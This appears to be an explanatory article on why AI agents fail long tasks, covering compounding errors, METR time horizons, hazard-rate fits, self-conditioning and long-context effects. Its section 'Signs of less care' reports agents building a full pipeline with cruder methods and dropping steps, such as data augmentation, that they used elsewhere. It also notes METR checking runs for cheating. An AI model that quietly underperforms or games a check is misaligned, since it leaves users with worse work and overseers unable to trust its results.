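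A tester can also reverse the procedure by putting an error into a pipeline and measuring how much accuracy it loses. *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (2026) did this with four small open models, in pipelines where each later stage saw only the output of the stage before it. After one error in the first stage, the pipelines kept between 23% and 67% of the accuracy they had without it. Dividing up a task can reduce accuracy even when no error is added. On 120 arithmetic problems, the pipeline did worse than a single direct request for three of the four models.

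### Giving the agents the plan

In half of the full runs, the prompt described every stage, with its inputs, outputs and standards. In the other half, it gave only the goal, the data and the form of the final answer. Claude Code scored 47% with either prompt. Codex scored 30% with the stage descriptions and 23% without them. The descriptions made so little difference that Horstmann and colleagues conclude the agents' main difficulty was carrying out the stages.

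When the agents chose their own stages, they simplified the work. Only the first and last of the seven stages appeared in every run, and the agents merged the others or replaced them with cruder methods. The run that merged the most stages got one line in ten right, the worst result. Runs that kept close to the standard stages could also fail, because one poor shortcut could spoil the rest.

The comparison shows that having the plan was not enough for the agents, but it is a weak test of their ability to plan. Body tracking was so poor that even an excellent plan could hardly have improved the final result. The labelled examples of body points, walking and leg contact that came with the shorter prompt also revealed part of the plan. Measuring planning ability requires tasks whose individual steps the agent can already do.

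### Signs of less care

The agents wrote simpler code when building the full pipeline than when working on the same stages separately. Claude Code trained its keypoint models for fewer passes through the data. Codex left out data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images), which it had used in every separate attempt. The walking classifiers no longer used measures calculated over a window of neighbouring frames, which every separate submission had included.

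Claude Code used an average of 5 of its 24 hours and Codex used 1, so the agents were not short of time. The table compares the average resources for the pipeline with the total for the seven separate stages.

| | Claude Code, seven stages alone | Claude Code, pipeline | Codex, seven stages alone | Codex, pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 8.1 | 5.0 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| Tokens written | 197,000 | 89,000 | 184,000 | 70,000 |

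An agent building the whole pipeline can be expected to save some work, since it can reuse code and what it has learned about the data. Claude Code also ran long jobs in parallel. But these savings don't explain why Codex stopped using augmentation, and they seem unlikely to fully explain why the amount written fell by more than half.

Horstmann and colleagues attribute the decline to lapses in attention and effort, and to difficulty managing a long task and finding information in a long context. They inferred these causes from the agents' code and stated reasoning, which isn't enough evidence to distinguish between them. An agent may also have left out augmentation to save time for other stages. Separating these possibilities requires controlled tests of effort.

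Simple mistakes cut some work short. In four cases, an agent stopped a training job because it mistook total processor time for elapsed time. One agent thought a job had been running for 7.6 hours when it had started 11 minutes earlier. In two runs, Claude Code accidentally ended its own session while trying to stop a script. The scaffold had included the full prompt in the command that started the agent, so a search for the script's name also found the agent. Such accidents are more likely in longer jobs, and a tester who sees only the unfinished work could mistake them for low effort.

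### Evidence from other data and newer models

All these results come from one pipeline, with three attempts per condition, and newer models have since replaced both of those tested. *Neurodata Without Boredom* (Zhang and Branson, 2026) covers a wider range of data, though Branson also worked on the fly study. Zhang and Branson had Claude Code and Codex, with the same two models, convert eight published sets of mouse brain recordings into a common format. The agents passed about 90% of the basic validation checks, but only 11 of 48 runs met the reference standard on every measure. These are partial scores within whole runs, so they don't measure a composition gap. Some mismatches were also harmless, such as giving a time in seconds where the reference used minutes.

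Zhang and Branson then tried newer models (Opus 5 and GPT-5.6), different prompts, and another scaffold. These changes could improve the results, but no combination eliminated failures over the whole task. Researchers can repeat the fly study on newer models because its data are public as *FlyOpto D2D*, and the code and tests are available separately.

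## Calculating how much failure small errors would produce

Small, independent errors are the first explanation to check when an agent fails a whole task, because a tester can calculate how much failure they would cause. If the agent does about as well as the calculation predicts, its score gives no reason to look for another cause. If it does much worse, something else is probably going wrong too.

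### Multiplying the success rates

Suppose a job has n steps and every one of them has to be right. The agent gets each step right with probability p, regardless of how the others went, and never repairs a mistake. Its chance of completing the job is then

p × p × … × p = pⁿ.

To find the length at which the agent has an even chance, set pⁿ equal to 0.5 and take natural logarithms of both sides:

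n = ln(0.5) / ln(p).

At 99% per step, this is −0.693 divided by −0.01005, or about 69 steps.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Length at which half of attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | almost never | 7 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

An agent that makes a tenth as many errors per step can complete jobs about ten times as long with the same chance of success. Small differences in the success rate per step therefore produce large differences in the success rate for long jobs. On a job with 100 steps, an agent succeeds 13% of the time at 98% per step, 37% at 99%, and 61% at 99.5%.

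Few tests of individual steps are precise enough to tell those rates apart. An agent that passes 100 out of 100 trials could still have a true success rate of 97%, and would then complete only 5% of 100-step jobs. To rule out a rate below 99.9% with 95% confidence, a tester would need about 3,000 passes without a failure.

Running the calculation backwards is often more practical. The tester starts with the score on the whole task, works out what success rate per step would produce it, and checks whether the step tests rule out that rate.

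When steps differ in difficulty, the tester multiplies their separate success rates. One weak step can cause more failures than all the others combined. If 99 steps succeed 99.9% of the time and the last succeeds half the time, the job succeeds 45% of the time. This agent needs help with the last step, and making it more careful in general would improve the result only slightly.

### Mistakes that the agent repairs

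An agent that checks its work can fix some of its errors before they do harm. If it still makes a mistake on 1% of steps but catches and fixes 90% of those mistakes, only 0.1% of steps end up wrong. Its chance of completing a 100-step job rises from 37% to 90%, and the job length at which it succeeds half the time rises from 69 steps to 693.

Checking can also introduce errors. Suppose the same agent still catches nine mistakes in ten but spoils one correct step in every 200 while checking. About 0.6% of steps now end up wrong, and the even-chance length drops to about 116 steps, which removes most of the benefit of checking.

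The success rate also depends on whether the agent can repair a mistake later. If it has to fix each mistake at once or not at all, the success rate still falls towards zero as the job grows, but more slowly. If every later step offers another chance to fix the mistake, the success rate can level off, as it did at 90% in the earlier example based on the formula from Dziri and colleagues. An agent limited to the immediate repairs described above would complete only 37% of 1,000-step jobs. Real jobs contain both kinds of mistake. For example, an agent can usually rewrite a faulty program but can't unsend an email.

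The best-known version of the compounding argument does not account for models correcting their errors. In talks from 2023, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, applied the argument to language models, which write one token at a time. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. LeCun concluded that models of this kind could not be made reliable without a fundamental redesign.

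The multiplication is right only if e is the chance of a mistake that leaves the final answer wrong. Most tokens could be different without making the answer wrong. A model that reasons at length can also notice a wrong line and redo it, and agents can correct themselves too. The rate of mistakes that still leave the answer wrong limits how long a job the model can complete, and that rate may be far below the rate at which the model makes mistakes.

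### LongCoT: easy steps and a low total

*LongCoT*, a benchmark from April 2026, shows how easily a tester can mistake compounding errors for a separate weakness. It has 2,500 expert-designed problems in chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic. Each has a short statement and an answer that a program can check, but solving it requires a model to work through a network of interdependent steps, which takes tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. The best scores at release came from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, both since replaced by newer models, which solved 9.8% and 6.1% of the problems.

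According to the paper, leading models can do each step on its own, so their failures reflect limits in reasoning over many steps. This is broadly true but doesn't specify what the limit is. The table shows the success rate per step that would produce GPT-5.2's score if independent errors were the only cause of failure.

| Number of dependent steps | Success per step that gives 9.8% overall |
|---|---|
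| 10 | 79% |
| 100 | 97.7% |
| 1,000 | 99.8% |

Most people would call a step easy if a model got it right 97.7% of the time, but a model with that accuracy would get about GPT-5.2's score on tasks that require a hundred such steps in a row. Gemini 3 Pro's lower score corresponds to 97.2% accuracy per step. So a low score on a task made of easy steps does not by itself show that a model lacks some further ability, such as planning or keeping track of a long argument.

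To show a separate deficit, a tester would need reliable success rates for the steps of each problem and a count of the steps the answer depends on. If there were a hundred such steps, each succeeded 99.5% of the time, and errors were independent, the model would still score 61%. A score of 9.8% would then be strong evidence of another cause. The steps are hard to count because a model may solve a chess or logic problem by trying several lines and dropping those that fail. A mistake on a dropped line doesn't affect the answer unless it makes the model drop the right line, in which case the model may get the answer wrong.

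LongCoT's results are also hard to reconcile with LeCun's version of the argument. For a model to solve 9.8% of problems that each took 50,000 tokens, no more than about one token in 21,500 could be a fatal error. The problems that GPT-5.2 solved may have been shorter than average, but it is still much more plausible that the model recovered from many of its slips.

Another way to test the explanation is to improve the steps. If errors compound, an agent that gets better at single steps should improve even more on whole tasks. The web agent in *Back to Basics* improved enough on single actions that its success on a chain of two should have risen from 30% to 64%, but its success on whole tasks hardly changed. Compounding error could not have been the main obstacle for that agent, even if it might have fitted the agent's original score well.

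### How METR measures the time horizon

Real jobs seldom have a countable number of steps, so METR's time horizon uses human working time instead. Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in a paper first published as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*.

The procedure is set out in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and asks them to complete the tasks as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR then runs an agent six times on each task, checks the runs for cheating, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. With t as the human time and T₅₀ as the 50% horizon, the curve has the form

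chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / T₅₀)ᵇ),

where b sets how steeply success falls. The 80% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 80%.

When METR first tested GPT-5 in 2025, it put the model's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Neither figure measures how long an agent can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

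The January 2026 version of the test has 228 tasks. The first four rows below are METR's January estimates, made before it corrected a curve-fitting error in March. The Opus 4.6 figure comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and the Mythos Preview figure comes from Metavert.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
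| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

For models released since 2023, the horizon doubled about every 131 days. The growth is beyond serious doubt, but the latest values are rough. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because hardly any of the tasks are that long. Only 31 tasks take eight hours or more, and METR timed people on five of those and estimated the times for the rest. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally.

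The human times are another source of uncertainty. METR treats the average time of successful human attempts as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis without that assumption, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single horizon.

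On 20 November 2026, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models kept improving exponentially on some kinds of work but remained weaker on work that required judgment. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. That looks more like a missing ability than an accumulation of small errors, and a curve based on task length alone can't distinguish the two.

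### Does the chance of failure stay constant?

An agent that can do an eight-hour task often can't do a 16-hour task, even one that consists of two eight-hour tasks in a row. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used compounding error to explain why. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that if it has not already failed, its chance of failing in the next minute of a task is always the same, where minutes measure how long a human would need. An agent with a 50% chance of completing an eight-hour task would then have a 25% chance of completing two in a row.

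This is the pⁿ calculation with minutes in place of steps, and it lets a tester work out every other horizon from the 50% one:

chance of success = 0.5^(t / T₅₀).

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. How the task is divided into steps makes no difference, because only the total time matters.

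The model fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve did, with one adjustable number instead of two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, from which the model predicted an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR estimated 15. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many steps that all have to succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes.

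The people METR tested did not follow the same pattern. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, their success rate would have fallen to 6% at 12 hours, but it was still more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but noted that pooling results from people of different ability would produce the same curve.

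Hamilton (2026) then fitted the data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool in studies of survival that allows the hazard to rise or fall with time. It adds a number called the shape, k:

chance of success = 0.5^((t / T₅₀)ᵏ).

The hazard is constant when k is 1, falls as the task gets longer when k is below 1, and rises when k is above 1. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model. It was between about 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. Newer models had a lower hazard overall, but their k was no closer to the human value.

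In February 2026, Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the constant-hazard model was probably wrong. Ord was persuaded because the shape parameter was significantly below 1 for every AI model. A better fit alone would have proved little, since a curve with an extra adjustable parameter always fits at least as well.

The change matters most for tasks much longer or shorter than the 50% horizon. The table gives the results for an agent whose 50% horizon is one hour.

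| | Constant hazard (shape 1) | Shape 0.6 | Shape 0.37 (human value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on one-minute tasks | 99% | 94% | 86% |
| Success on 15-minute tasks | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| Success on four-hour tasks | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Success on eight-hour tasks | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |
| 80% horizon | 19 minutes | 9 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 52 seconds | 3 seconds | 0.04 seconds |

On four-hour tasks, the agent is more than three times as likely to succeed with a shape of 0.6 as with a constant hazard. But it is less reliable on short tasks, and the longest task it can complete 99% of the time takes 3 seconds instead of 52. If horizons double every 131 days and the shape stays the same, the 99% horizon reaches a given length about 2.2 years after the 50% horizon does under a constant hazard, and about 3.7 years after it with a shape of 0.6.

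The bottom row deserves little weight. It implies that skilled professionals who can do half of all one-hour tasks fail 14% of one-minute tasks, which they don't, and its 99% horizon of a twenty-fifth of a second has no practical meaning. Most of the data used to fit the curves is around the middle, so the curves are a poor guide to the ends.

The hazard can also fall on long tasks in METR's own curve, and the data favour neither that curve nor the Weibull, since Hamilton found that each fit seven models better. Yet Ord estimates that the Weibull's 99% horizon is about a twentieth as long as that of METR's curve. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because it seems more plausible before considering the data, but he considers 99% horizons deeply uncertain, which is a serious gap for anyone who needs to report an agent's reliability.

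More testing could settle the matter, but only with a very large number of tasks. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. If faulty marking made 1% of the tasks impossible to pass, even a perfect agent would score no more than 99%. Hamilton estimates that comparing the two curves at failure rates of around one in 10,000 would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

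### A mixture of easy and impossible tasks

METR's data can't show whether an agent's accuracy on each step rises or falls during a run. The curves compare success on short tasks with success on different, longer tasks, and don't record when in a run the agent went wrong. Hamilton took the falling hazard as a sign that agents do better as a task goes on, because those that get past the early difficulties rarely fail later. Testing that would require measurements taken during the run.

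The hazard can also appear to fall when no agent's hazard changes. Suppose an agent is well suited to half the tasks in a test, and its success rate on them drops by half with every five hours of task length. It is poorly suited to the other tasks, and its success rate on them drops by half with every 20 minutes. The hazard is constant within each group, but across the whole test the agent succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks and 29% of four-hour tasks, where a constant hazard would predict 6% at four hours. Its chance of failing in the next minute appears to fall from 1.8% at the start to 0.2% after four hours, because by then it has already failed nearly all the tasks that suit it badly. Ord had described this effect in a footnote to the 2025 essay.

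METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that such mixing is substantial. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and varied between runs on the rest. If it had had an even chance of success on every run of every task, all six runs would have passed or all six would have failed on about 3% of the tasks. The actual share was around two thirds.

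For tasks of this length, the 50% figure mostly reflects which tasks GPT-5 could do, and only partly how often it made mistakes on tasks it could do. Multiplying 50% by itself predicts a 25% chance of success on a job made of two such tasks, which would be wrong in most cases and right only as an average over many random pairs. If GPT-5 always succeeds on both tasks, it should usually complete the job, and if it always fails one of them, it never will.

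Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI systems than tasks that take two minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly as METR had assumed. A constant hazard per human minute can't produce this pattern, because an agent that succeeded on 80% of two-minute tasks would then succeed on only 3.5% of 30-minute tasks, since it would have to get through 15 two-minute stretches in a row.

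Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may be because an extra half-hour of human work sometimes consists of typing and looking things up, which take an agent little effort and give it few chances to fail.

METR's choice of tasks makes the step-by-step calculation even less suitable. METR leaves out jobs that anyone could split into independent pieces, and counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task in its collection is more like fixing a complicated program, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. The formula pⁿ fits the separate mathematics problems much better than it fits this kind of repair work.

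Compounding error therefore remains a good baseline for a job with a known number of similar steps, but the shape of a time-horizon curve is weak evidence for or against it. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. If an agent passes some runs and fails others in different places, small random errors are a likely cause, and a second attempt or a better check may be enough to fix the problem. If it fails every run at the same point, it probably can't do that step in that setting. Compounding can also make an agent fail every run at different points, because an agent that succeeds on 5% of attempts will fail six in a row about three times in four.

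## Separating long context from earlier mistakes

The formula pⁿ assumes that an agent's hundredth step is no harder than its first. Later steps can be harder for two reasons. First, the model has more text to take into account, and the facts it needs may be a long way back. Second, the text may contain the model's own mistakes, which tend to make it produce more of them, an effect called self-conditioning.

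If the length of the record causes a model's errors, shortening it should help, whatever it contains. If the model's earlier mistakes cause them, correcting those mistakes should help even when the record stays just as long.

### A running sum with nothing to plan

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025; ICLR 2026) separated the two effects with a very simple task. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and writes the new total. The words determine each step and the dictionary supplies every fact, so the model doesn't have to plan or use knowledge of its own.

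The researchers tested seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and required them to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If the error rate were constant, it would have to be about 4.5% per turn to produce this result, which is hard to reconcile with a nearly perfect first turn.

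The models stayed almost perfect over long runs when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers, so neither half of the step was difficult. Their accuracy fell slowly when they were given the numbers and had to keep a running total, and much faster when they also had to look up each number.

Sinha and colleagues tested whether the turns got harder by checking, on each turn, if the model had updated its own last total correctly. Suppose the right total is 57, the model has written 67, and the next number is −20. An answer of 47 counts as a correct turn, although the run as a whole has already failed. Carrying an earlier mistake forward therefore doesn't lower this score. The score still fell as the runs went on, so the models were making new mistakes more often, which compounding at a constant error rate can't explain.

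### Editing the history

The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with their own, in the same format, and chose what share would be wrong. They measured how often the model got turn 100 right. If the history contains no errors, any fall in accuracy since the first turn must come from length. Any further fall when a history of the same length contains errors must come from those errors.

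Both long context and earlier mistakes lowered accuracy. With an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, but larger models lost less. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were still nearly perfect. Errors in the history lowered accuracy further, and the drop grew with the share of errors. Increasing model size didn't reduce this effect, which also appeared in the three largest models.

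The design is good, but two details limit what it shows about length. A hundred turns of this task probably fill only a few thousand tokens, which is short by current standards. An error-free history also gives the model a hundred correct examples to imitate, so the test may understate how much length hurts performance.

A model may also respond differently to mistakes that researchers insert than to mistakes it made itself. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) examined whether models repeat a move they have just seen fail. Writing a failed move into the record made a model more likely to play that move if it would never have chosen it otherwise. But the mistakes a model makes in real play are mostly moves it was already inclined to make. Models repeated those moves less often when the failed attempt was kept in the record than when it was deleted, though they still repeated them fairly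 often.

Earlier mistakes seem to lead to later ones partly because models copy them. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested small models that call tools. Rewording the error message after a failed call had almost no effect on whether the model made the same call again, but replacing the text of the failed call with a description of what had gone wrong eliminated exact repeats.

Carrying a wrong value forward is a different fault from making errors more often. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process a ledger of 400 records and number each one. In a follow-up, Serval changed one of the model's numbers to be ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. Each new step was correct given the one before, so Sinha and colleagues' score for single turns would not have fallen. When a line before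 each message gave the true count, the model returned to the correct count within two steps.

### Reasoning before each answer

However, when Sinha and colleagues repeated the edited-history test with Qwen3 models that reason before answering, accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. The models' reasoning training rewards correct results, which may make them less likely to continue whatever pattern is in the context. Their software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so each turn starts relatively fresh.

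The results don't show which explanation is right. Gemma 3 models, prompted to write out their working, still made more mistakes when the history contained errors. But those models stopped reasoning unless their earlier working stayed in the history, so they differed from the Qwen3 models both in training and in what the history included.

Other remedies did less or applied less widely:

- Telling the model to check its last total first helped Gemma 3 in early turns, but the checking used up its context window sooner. It hardly helped the Qwen3 reasoning models, which made mistakes in the checking itself.
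- Showing the model only its most recent turns helped a lot. This works for a running sum because the last total is all the model needs, but many jobs depend on something from much earlier.
- Taking a majority vote among several answers gave only a small improvement.

Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words all at once and measured the longest list they could sum correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six words. With reasoning, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, Grok 4 managed 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would have made about one error in 10,000 steps and Claude Sonnet 4 about one in 2,000. These results are from 2025, and newer models have since replaced all six of these models.

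Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, found that a reasoning model can also carry exact values through many turns. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, use 196 tool calls in sequence to compute MD5, an algorithm that turns a text into a fixed-length code. The tools did the arithmetic, while the model had to copy four large numbers correctly from each call to the next. Of the runs on one provider's servers, 34 reached an answer and 21 of those (62%) were right, which corresponds to about 99.8% accuracy per call. These rates exclude another 71 runs that never produced an answer, some of which the researchers had cut short.

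The model succeeded only when its reasoning from earlier turns stayed in its context. Without that reasoning, it failed on the same input, usually within the first 24 calls, and moving the identical text into the visible reply didn't help. The Qwen3 models had done well without their old reasoning, so whether it's best to keep it probably depends on how a model was trained. A tester who deletes old reasoning to save space may cause a failure that looks like an effect of long context.

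Nobody seems to have repeated the edited-history test on the leading models of late 2026. Those models still get worse as tasks get longer. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), where models write code for simulated three-dimensional worlds, Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code and GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth as high on 13-step sequences as on short ones. GPT-6 Astra declined least when it ran in OpenAI's Codex scaffold. The benchmark does not separate the effects of length, earlier mistakes and ordinary compounding.

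### Length without earlier mistakes

The cleanest evidence on the effect of length comes from adding text that doesn't change the task. According to Serval's review of earlier work, Du and colleagues found in 2025 that performance drops with length even when a model can retrieve every fact it needs, and even when the extra text is blank space. Serval also cites a 2025 experiment in which Laban and colleagues spread a task's instructions over several turns of a conversation. Models that went wrong did not recover. This result mixes the effects of length and earlier mistakes, because the model's early wrong guess stays in the conversation, although the result is often described as a problem of long conversations.

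Serval's own experiment shows why a single accuracy figure can mislead. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched off, had to write each record's number, copy a code, add two integers, and report whether the code had appeared before. Over 20 runs of 400 steps, the model wrote the record number correctly every time, and errors in copying and adding showed no clear rise. Errors in recognising repeated codes rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second.

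That rise came partly from harder steps late in a run. Some codes reappeared after 150 or 300 steps, which could only happen late, and the model missed many of those. For codes that reappeared after 5 or 40 steps, it missed 7 of 120 in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second. The model also began to report new codes as old ones, perhaps because it had seen so many by then. A tester who compares early and late accuracy therefore has to match the steps for difficulty first.

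Serval then inserted a block of irrelevant text before each step. The count, which had been perfect, went wrong in all 20 runs, and on one of the two machines 63% of lines had the wrong number. Copying and adding hardly changed. Total length can't be the main reason, because each block was removed from the record after its step and the prompt at step 100 was only about 14% longer than before. A shorter block listing the codes already seen, which should have been useful, made the count even worse. The inserted text seems to have broken the pattern the model was continuing by separating the last number it wrote from the next one. When Serval supplied the exact count before each message, the irrelevant text caused no counting errors.

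Newer models read long documents well. The best score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-LCR v1.1*, which tests reasoning over documents of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, is 88.7%, from Kimi K3. The score doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the test has no short version of the same questions. The test also doesn't cover contexts of a million tokens, and it measures how well a model uses text that someone else wrote, whereas an agent late in a long task has to use a record it wrote itself.

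### When the mistake is also in the world

In the running sum, the total exists only in the conversation, so correcting the history fully undoes a mistake. An agent's mistake usually also changes something outside the conversation, such as a file or a database. If a tester deletes the mistake from the history but doesn't restore the database, the history the agent sees no longer matches the database.

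Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, measured how well models continue a task after an error. They stopped agents partway through planning tasks, at 319 points where the agent had saved a wrong value, such as the wrong venue in a weekly plan. They stored the exact state of the task and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue from it with different versions of the record. They then measured the share of the next few entries that the model got right.

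| Change to the record, with the wrong value still saved | Entries right | Entries right in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Added a true note that named the mistake and gave the correct value | 66% | 51%, with an empty note of the same length |
| Rewrote the mistake as if the agent had saved the correct value | 44% | 50%, with the record unchanged |

Both changes showed the model the correct value, but the rewritten record also implied that the work was done. The two versions differed in other ways too, such as who seemed to be speaking, so the whole difference can't be attributed to truth. A second experiment kept the record fixed and varied whether a database write had really happened. When it had, a message that the write had succeeded raised success on the whole task from 38% to 49%, compared with a message that it had failed. When the write had not happened, the same success message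 lowered success on the task from 45% to 28%.

To measure self-conditioning in an agent, a tester therefore has to correct the agent's files and databases as well as the record of its earlier steps. Even then, any improvement may come from the later steps having correct inputs. A better comparison starts two runs from the same correct files and databases. In one, the record shows several mistakes and their repair. In the other, it shows the same work done correctly, with harmless text added to match the length. A difference between the two runs would come from the agent seeing the mistakes. A third run with a short, accurate summary instead of the full record would show how much length matters.

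Without such experiments, most evidence on agents comes from observing where they fail. The review *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in one set of repeated runs, a tool call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual if the previous call had been, even after controlling for the model and the task. In Vending-Bench, where agents run a simulated vending-machine business, every model had runs that went badly off course, and these breakdowns did not coincide with a full context window. This is evidence against context length as the cause in Vending-Bench, but it doesn't show that earlier mistakes were the cause.

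Labels on failed runs are even weaker evidence. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% resembled self-conditioning. Many of those agents had repeated an action or misjudged their progress, which could have other causes. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data analyses, separately labels turns that are correct in themselves but start from a wrong earlier result. Failures specific to long tasks made up 52% of GPT-5.4's errors, and these turns were the largest group among them. Clearing the record would not fix a wrong result that has been carried over, so intermediate values need to be checked.

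Earlier mistakes are sometimes followed by better results. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had recovered from one error recovered from 76% of later errors of the same type, but only 47.5% of errors of a different type. The agents may have learned from the first recovery, or some types of error may be easier to fix. In *Evaluating Long-Horizon Reasoning and Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Schweim and Ahmad (2026) had ten models extend a growing program and gave them one chance to fix each failure. Some smaller models recovered well but didn't get very far, so testers should measure recovery separately from how far a model gets.

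### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

A public argument in 2025 shows how easily people confuse these causes. *The Illusion of Thinking*, an Apple paper by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), tested reasoning models on puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present.

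Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved Tower of Hanoi almost perfectly with five disks. All the reasoning models got worse as the puzzles grew, and on Tower of Hanoi the accuracy of most of them fell to near zero at around eight or nine disks. As they neared that point, they wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt didn't help. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

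*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) attributes the models' failures to the test's design. Some River Crossing puzzles were impossible to solve because they had six or more pairs and a boat that held only three, but models still got zero for them. Lawsen also argued that long move lists run into output limits, and cited a model that said it would stop to avoid making its answer too long. When asked for a program that prints the moves for a 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, several models wrote a correct one, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

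The objection about impossible puzzles is right, but the one about output limits is much weaker. By Lawsen's corrected estimate of ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for about 12 disks, well beyond the point where the models failed. Lawsen suggests that models stop early because they misjudge their limits. But in a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues point out that with eight disks, the first illegal or wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255. Stopping early would leave out moves at the end, which doesn't explain a wrong move near the start. The revision also dropped the impossible puzzles, and the models still mostly failed River Crossing with three or more pairs, even though the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves.

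Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested both objections with Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. For Towers of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time, giving the current position each time, so no answer had to be long. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. In River Crossing, the number of ways to go wrong mattered more than the number of moves. The model solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three.

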